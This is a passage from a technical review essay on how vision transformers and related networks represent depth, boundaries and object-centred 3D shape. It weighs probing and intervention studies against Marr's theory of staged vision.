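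VGGT was not trained for this task, so Bonnen and colleagues used the confidence estimates it already produces for each pixel of its depth maps. They ran it on each pair of pictures and took the odd object to be the one whose pairs had the lowest confidence. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The human score corresponds to about 86 per cent correct on a three-way choice. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's input features, scored 28.5.

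Part of that last gap may come from the scoring, because Bonnen and colleagues used feature similarity for DINOv2 but confidence for VGGT. El Banani and colleagues' results also show that DINOv2 can match many points when the viewpoints are close. Still, the gap is more than 50 points, and training on several views is the obvious explanation for most of it.

The same trials also tended to be hard for VGGT and for people. People were right 63.0 per cent of the time on the trials where VGGT's confidence separated the objects least, and 92.5 per cent where it separated them most. Bonnen and colleagues recorded the first layer at which VGGT's features picked out the odd object and kept doing so in all later layers. For each additional layer, people tended to think for about 31 milliseconds longer. This relationship looks strong when trials are averaged in groups, with a correlation of 0.80, but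 the correlation was only 0.16 after allowing for VGGT's confidence.

Bonnen and colleagues point out that these similarities may reflect the difficulty of the trials rather than a shared method. People move their eyes back and forth between the pictures, whereas VGGT processes them in one pass. The task also doesn't require recovering an object's shape accurately. In the examples Bonnen and colleagues visualised, attention at layer 15 linked each point on an object to the same point in the other view, and the odd picture can be identified just by finding that two pictures have few such links. A more demanding test would be to collect judgements of surface orientation at hundreds of points, as Koenderink and colleagues did with pictures of sculptures, and check whether people and VGGT misjudge the relief in the same way.

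## The order of stages and object-centred shape

A network can identify two pictures as showing the same object by matching points between them, without storing a description of the object's shape. Marr expected vision to end in such a description, progressing from image features to visible surfaces and then to a 3D model in coordinates attached to the object.

This claim is about dependence as well as order, because each stage uses the result of the one before. If boundaries become readable in an earlier layer than depth, that fits the claim but doesn't establish it, since a network could compute each from the pixels independently.

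### Faces rebuilt from three levels of a network

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Marr in Face*, tested the whole sequence on photographs of celebrities and on rendered scans of 41 heads, turned by up to 90 degrees either way. Their main network is a 12-layer transformer that restricts attention to square windows, which grow from an eighth of the image's width in the first layers to the whole image in the last.

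At three levels, every window has an extra token that collects information from the patch tokens by attention. Small decoders turn this token into a depth map, an albedo map, a camera direction and a description of the light. A rendering program combines these outputs from all the windows into a picture, and the training loss measures how far that picture is from the original, without using true depth.

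At the low level, the depth map was a flat plane with the face painted on it. At the middle level, the surface tilted in different directions but stayed shallow, like a face on a coin. At the high level, it had the full relief of a face. Across the three levels, variation in depth rose from 0.2 to 2.0 to 16.3 on the researchers' scale, while variation in surface normals went from 1.2 to 52.4 to 41.8. Four other architectures, two of them convolutional, showed the same order. The low and middle levels always placed the camera directly in front of the depth map, whereas the high level produced a frontal face and turned the camera by up to about 50 degrees. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as Marr's sequence, with a switch to object-centred coordinates at the end.

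However, much of the sequence could come from the probe, because the network isn't frozen and the loss trains it together with the decoders. Finding depth at the high level is therefore more like finding it in DUSt3R than in a classifier.

The decoders can also explain one picture in several ways, like the painter and the sculptor in Adelson and Pentland's workshop. A flat depth map at the low level shows that the decoder could reproduce the picture with paint alone, so the early layers may still contain information about depth. The shallow relief at the middle level is also ambiguous, because shading doesn't determine how deep a relief is (the bas-relief ambiguity). The normals varied more at the middle level than at the high level, although depth varied only an eighth as much. A rippled surface could produce this, because short rises and falls can be steep without adding up to much depth.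 The decoder may have been using these slopes, as it used paint, to reproduce the picture.

The object-centred coordinates probably come from the loss, which compares the original photograph with two renderings, one from the predicted depth and albedo maps and one from mirrored copies of them. If the maps contained a head turned to the left, the mirrored copies would show a head turned to the right and match the photograph badly. Both renderings can match if the maps contain a symmetrical frontal face and the camera is turned instead.

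Even the high level falls short of Marr's 3D model. A depth map has one value per point, so it can't represent the back of the head. The high level divided faces into parts such as the forehead and jaw, which resembles Marr's hierarchy. But the six pieces were built into the design, and the network learned only how to use them.

The probe alone doesn't determine the outcome. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same design on frontal faces only, or on faces turned to one fixed angle, even the high level produced a shallow relief. Varied viewpoints are therefore necessary, as geometry predicts, because a large turn of the head reveals how far the nose sticks out. The growing windows can't fully explain the order of stages, since an ordinary vision transformer, where attention covers the whole image from the first layer, gave the same order. A clearer test would train only the decoders, on a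 frozen face-recognition network, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights.

### Boundaries and depth in a classifier

Sanghavi did use a frozen network, a vision transformer trained on class labels, and fitted linear probes for boundaries and depth at every layer. The boundary labels came from 500 photographs on which several people had drawn outlines. A patch counted as a boundary if it touched a line that most of the people agreed on.

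*Average precision* measures how well a probe ranks boundary patches above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.34 because about 34% of the test patches lie on a boundary. Depth errors are in units of 10 m, so an error of 0.0875 is 87.5 cm.

| Layer | Boundary precision, trained | Boundary precision, random weights | Depth error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first layer) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.1127 |
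| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 0.1076 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.0875 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.0878 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.0875 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.0992 |

Sanghavi's main conclusion is that boundaries are most readable at layer 5 and depth at layer 8, because depth requires evidence from the whole image. But the depth error is 0.0875 at both layers, and the root-mean-square errors, 0.1222 and 0.1220, are practically equal. With a nonlinear probe, boundaries were most readable at layers 6 and 7 and depth at layer 6, so depth no longer came later than boundaries.

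Where the two signals improve is better evidence of their order than where they peak. By layer 3, the boundary score had made 96 per cent of its total gain, but the depth error had made only 20 per cent of its improvement. Most of the remaining improvement in depth came in the next layer, where the error fell to 0.0887. Boundaries therefore seem to come first, but only by about one layer, and the two scores are of different kinds and were measured on different photographs.

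As with depth, the random-weight control shows that training matters, since training accounts for 0.23 of the boundary score at layer 5. But a random network still scores well above 0.34, so its tokens keep much of the local contrast between patches.

When Sanghavi copied the depth component of one picture's tokens into another's at layer 8, the effect on the depth reading fell from 76 per cent at layer 9 to 40 per cent at layer 10 and 18 per cent at layer 12. After a copy at layer 5, 54 per cent of the effect remained at layer 6 and 32 per cent at layer 7.

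Sanghavi infers that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. But each layer has its own probe, so a change in the direction that encodes depth would produce the same result. If the copied component passed through a layer unchanged and the next probe read along a direction 40 degrees away, 77 per cent of the effect would remain, since cos 40° = 0.77. Measuring the angles between the probes would help distinguish these explanations.

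None of this shows that the network uses boundaries to compute depth. To test that, a researcher could remove the boundary information at layer 3, run the remaining layers, and train new depth probes on layer 5. If depth depends on boundaries, the errors should grow most where one object stands in front of another. The most direct evidence that one stage feeds another still comes from InceptionV1, whose weights show how boundary units combine edges with changes in texture.

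### One vector per object

An object-centred description of shape has to stay the same when the camera moves. The label "mug" also stays the same, but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't describe shape.

Detection transformers are a natural place to look, because they gather information about each object into one vector. These networks find the objects in a picture and output a label and a rectangular box for each. Their final layers start from a set of vectors called *object queries*, and attention fills each one with information about a candidate object. In *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026) froze five detection transformers trained on boxes and labels without any 3D information, then trained probes to use each object's finished query to predict how far away the object was.

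For comparison, the same probes were trained on the box alone. The table gives the average error in metres for DETR, the original detection transformer, on rendered street scenes, where only cars were tested, and on photographs of rooms from NYUv2.

| Input to the probe | Kind of probe | Street scenes | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | linear | 4.27 | 0.87 |
| Box | nonlinear | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| Object query | linear | 1.01 | 0.58 |
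| Object query | nonlinear | 0.54 | 0.51 |

A car's box already reveals a lot about its distance because most cars have similar heights. The familiar-size formula divides by the object's height in the image, which a weighted sum can't do. This probably explains why the nonlinear box probe is so much better than the linear one. The queries contain information beyond the box, since they reduce the nonlinear probe's error by about half on streets and a third in rooms. Some of that information may be the object's category, which indicates what true height to assume.

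In a further test on real street photographs, nonlinear probes predicted each object's 3D position. DETR's average error was 0.33 m sideways, 0.12 m vertically and 1.03 m forward, for objects at a median distance of 25 m. MonoDETR, which learns from true 3D boxes, had a forward error of 0.64 m.

All these positions are relative to the camera, so the queries hold a viewer-centred description sorted by object. Marr's final stage requires more than this. The length, width and height of a car would be better targets for a probe, because they don't change with the viewpoint. The probe would have to work equally well on cars seen from the front and the side, and be more accurate than a guess based only on the object's category. Kim and colleagues didn't intervene on the queries, so we don't know whether the networks use distance to place their boxes.

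### A map of the scene

Some descriptions, such as floor plans, are independent of the camera but don't belong to any one object. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, looked for a similar kind of description in two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They rendered 1,000 scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a flat floor, filmed each scene with a moving camera, and averaged the activations for each object.

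The raw activations contained little sign of a map. At layer 17 of Qwen, a simple classifier identified every object's shape, but a linear probe for the object's x position on the floor did worse than guessing the average. A probe for z explained 28 per cent of the variation. Wang and Gao attribute this to depth cues, but z in these scenes is the height of an object's centre above the floor, which equals its radius, so the result may only reflect size.

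Wang and Gao then tried to strip out colour and shape. A red cube appears at random positions in many scenes, so averaging its activations over all of them should cancel the effect of position and leave what red cubes have in common. If the columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors that span these averages for every kind of object, the cleaned activation is

h′ = h − WWᵀh.

In the middle layers, the main directions of variation in h′ roughly matched the layout of the scene. Wang and Gao measured this by taking the squared difference between the activations of each pair of objects, weighting it less the farther apart the objects were in the scene, and summing over all pairs. A low total means that neighbouring objects have similar activations. The total was lowest in the middle layers, relative to the total after the activations were randomly reassigned. But objects that are close together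 on the floor are usually close together in the picture too, so the pattern may partly reflect distances in the picture. Repeating the calculation with those distances would show how much of it does.

Wang and Gao state in their abstract that this map controls the models' spatial outputs, but their experiment didn't measure the models' answers. They pushed activations along the x-position probe's direction, and the probe's reading moved the expected way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for a direction that the probe couldn't read. The test is circular in the same way as ablating a probe's own direction, because the same probe supplied the direction and measured the effect.

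Wang and Gao's behavioural test has a different flaw. Its questions identify objects by colour and shape, as in "the magenta cube", so shuffling the colours can change the correct answer. If a magenta cube and a cyan cube swap colours, "the magenta cube" now refers to an object in a different place. If the magenta goes to a sphere instead, there may be no magenta cube left. When they asked Qwen which of two objects was closer to a third, shuffling the colours without moving anything changed 41.0 per cent of the answers, and moving the objects changed 48.6 per cent. They conclude that the model fails to separate where an object is from what it looks like, because a change of colour should not affect answers based on position. Since the correct answers may have changed too, the 41.0 per cent is not evidence against a map. I find it more worrying that moving the objects changed only 7.3 per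 cent of answers about left, right, front and behind, where we would expect many more to change if the model used the objects' positions.

The best evidence that a layout in the middle layers is useful comes from training. Wang and Gao fine-tuned both models for 500 steps with a penalty that made the middle-layer activations of neighbouring objects more alike. Qwen then scored 35.6 per cent on VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about real videos, compared with 29.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 28.7 with a penalty based on distances in the picture. Later layers can evidently benefit from a 3D layout once training has strengthened it. This result doesn't show how much the original models relied on such a layout, and a layout doesn't describe the objects' shapes.

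A network with a stored model of an object's shape should also be able to compare two pictures it processed separately. VGGT's human-level score on the odd-one-out task doesn't test this, because Bonnen and colleagues gave it the pictures in pairs and it could match their points directly. The best network that processed each picture alone, the largest version of DINOv2, was only about half as accurate as people. These studies give good evidence of object-centred shape only in the face network, where the loss favoured it.

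### Why geometry fades in the last layers

In Sanghavi's classifier, the boundary score at the last layer is barely above that of random weights, and the depth error has risen almost halfway back to its starting value. In DINOv2, geometry is also most readable before the last layer.

Sanghavi suggests that the last layers specialise in telling classes apart and discard spatial detail, but didn't test this. The architecture suggests a more specific cause, because the classifier computes its label from the class token alone. In the last layer, attention copies information into the class token from the patch tokens as they were before that layer, so the layer's changes to the patch tokens have no effect on the loss. The layer's weights suit the class token, and the changes they make to the patch tokens are a side effect. DINOv2's loss does depend on the final patch tokens, which may help preserve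 local information. This side effect can't fully explain the classifier's loss of spatial detail, though, since its boundary score has already fallen to 0.803 at layer 8.

In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that shifts from locating an object to categorising it. The classifier applies one transformer layer 12 times in a row. After each step, the researchers checked whether the patch that received the most attention from the class token lay on the object. For the best attention head, this happened most often around the middle steps and less often later. Classification accuracy stayed low for about six steps, then rose sharply and kept improving as localisation declined.

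The late layers of DINOv2 also move its patch tokens in increasingly similar ways. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) found in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* that the changes from one layer to the next end up in only about six dimensions. A linear probe for depth can subtract a vector that is added to every patch. But transformers rescale tokens before using them, so a large shared vector shrinks the differences between patches, and small differences are harder for a probe to learn from limited data. If the part that distinguishes a token has length 1 and a shared part at right angles to it grows from 2 to 10, the distinguishing part falls from 0.45 to 0.10 once the token is rescaled to length 1.

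A weak reading at the last layer doesn't mean that the information is gone, as Hackett and colleagues' work on the robot-control model showed.

### Whether a network with skip connections needs stages

If F₁ is what the first layer of a transformer adds to the tokens, F₂ what the second adds, and so on, then after L layers

h_L = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + … + F_L(h_{L−1}).

Engineers call the path that carries the old value forward a *skip connection*. It gives each layer access to the original patch and everything earlier layers added, except for anything a layer has cancelled. A network with skip connections could improve its estimates of both boundaries and depth a little at every layer, as DUSt3R does with its matches and geometry, so it doesn't have to finish finding boundaries before it starts on depth.

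The order of the layers still matters in ordinary networks. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) ran the layers of a trained vision transformer in random order, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.6 per cent to below 1 per cent. They then trained the network further, with a new random order for each batch of images, and its accuracy in random order rose to 62.8 per cent. Giving every layer its current position as an extra input raised this only to 63.6 per cent. The incoming tokens apparently contain most of the information a layer needs to perform the right computation at each position.

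Jacobs and colleagues found that the layers of trained vision transformers fall into a few phases, which are runs of neighbouring layers with similar activations. In DINOv2, replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, while replacing it with one from a different phase made the network fail. This is good evidence that the phases perform different computations, but not that they match Marr's stages, because the researchers identified phases by how similar the activations were and not by what they represented.

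They also trained copies of a 12-layer DINOv2 to reproduce its activations at every layer, using only a few distinct layers, each repeated several times. With two distinct layers, the copy kept 96 per cent of the original's classification accuracy, but its depth error on NYUv2 rose by 12 per cent, from 0.578 to 0.648. This copy classified slightly better than a smaller DINOv2, but even a copy with four distinct layers estimated depth less accurately than that smaller network. Geometry may therefore depend on layers having their own weights more than classification does, though part of the difference could come from the copies' training, which gave extra weight to the class token. An untrained network was even easier to copy than a trained one, so the success of the copies is weak evidence that training creates the phases.

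*Block-Recurrent Dynamics* left open whether one layer could replace all the others. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that the copies published in the earlier paper keep several distinct layers and still perform worse than the original. Byra and colleagues trained their single-layer network from scratch, and it scored 77.9 per cent on ImageNet, against 78.9 for an ordinary transformer with ten times as many parameters. The tokens have to be wide enough, since a version with half as many numbers per token scored only 68.1 per cent, against 78.2 for its ordinary counterpart.

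This network uses the same weights at every step, but its behaviour changes from step to step. In the units that Byra and colleagues examined, the preferred patterns changed from simple repeating textures in early steps to more structured ones later. In another test, they removed 60 per cent of the directions in one of the layer's weight matrices. Accuracy was about 54 per cent when they chose the directions separately for each step, but only 23 per cent when they removed the same ones at every step.

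Skip connections therefore allow stages but don't require them, and the stages don't need separate weights. In the single-layer network, the sequence arises because the tokens change each time the layer is applied. Byra and colleagues tested this network only on classification, so it remains open whether one repeated layer could produce depth and surface normals as well as an ordinary network does.
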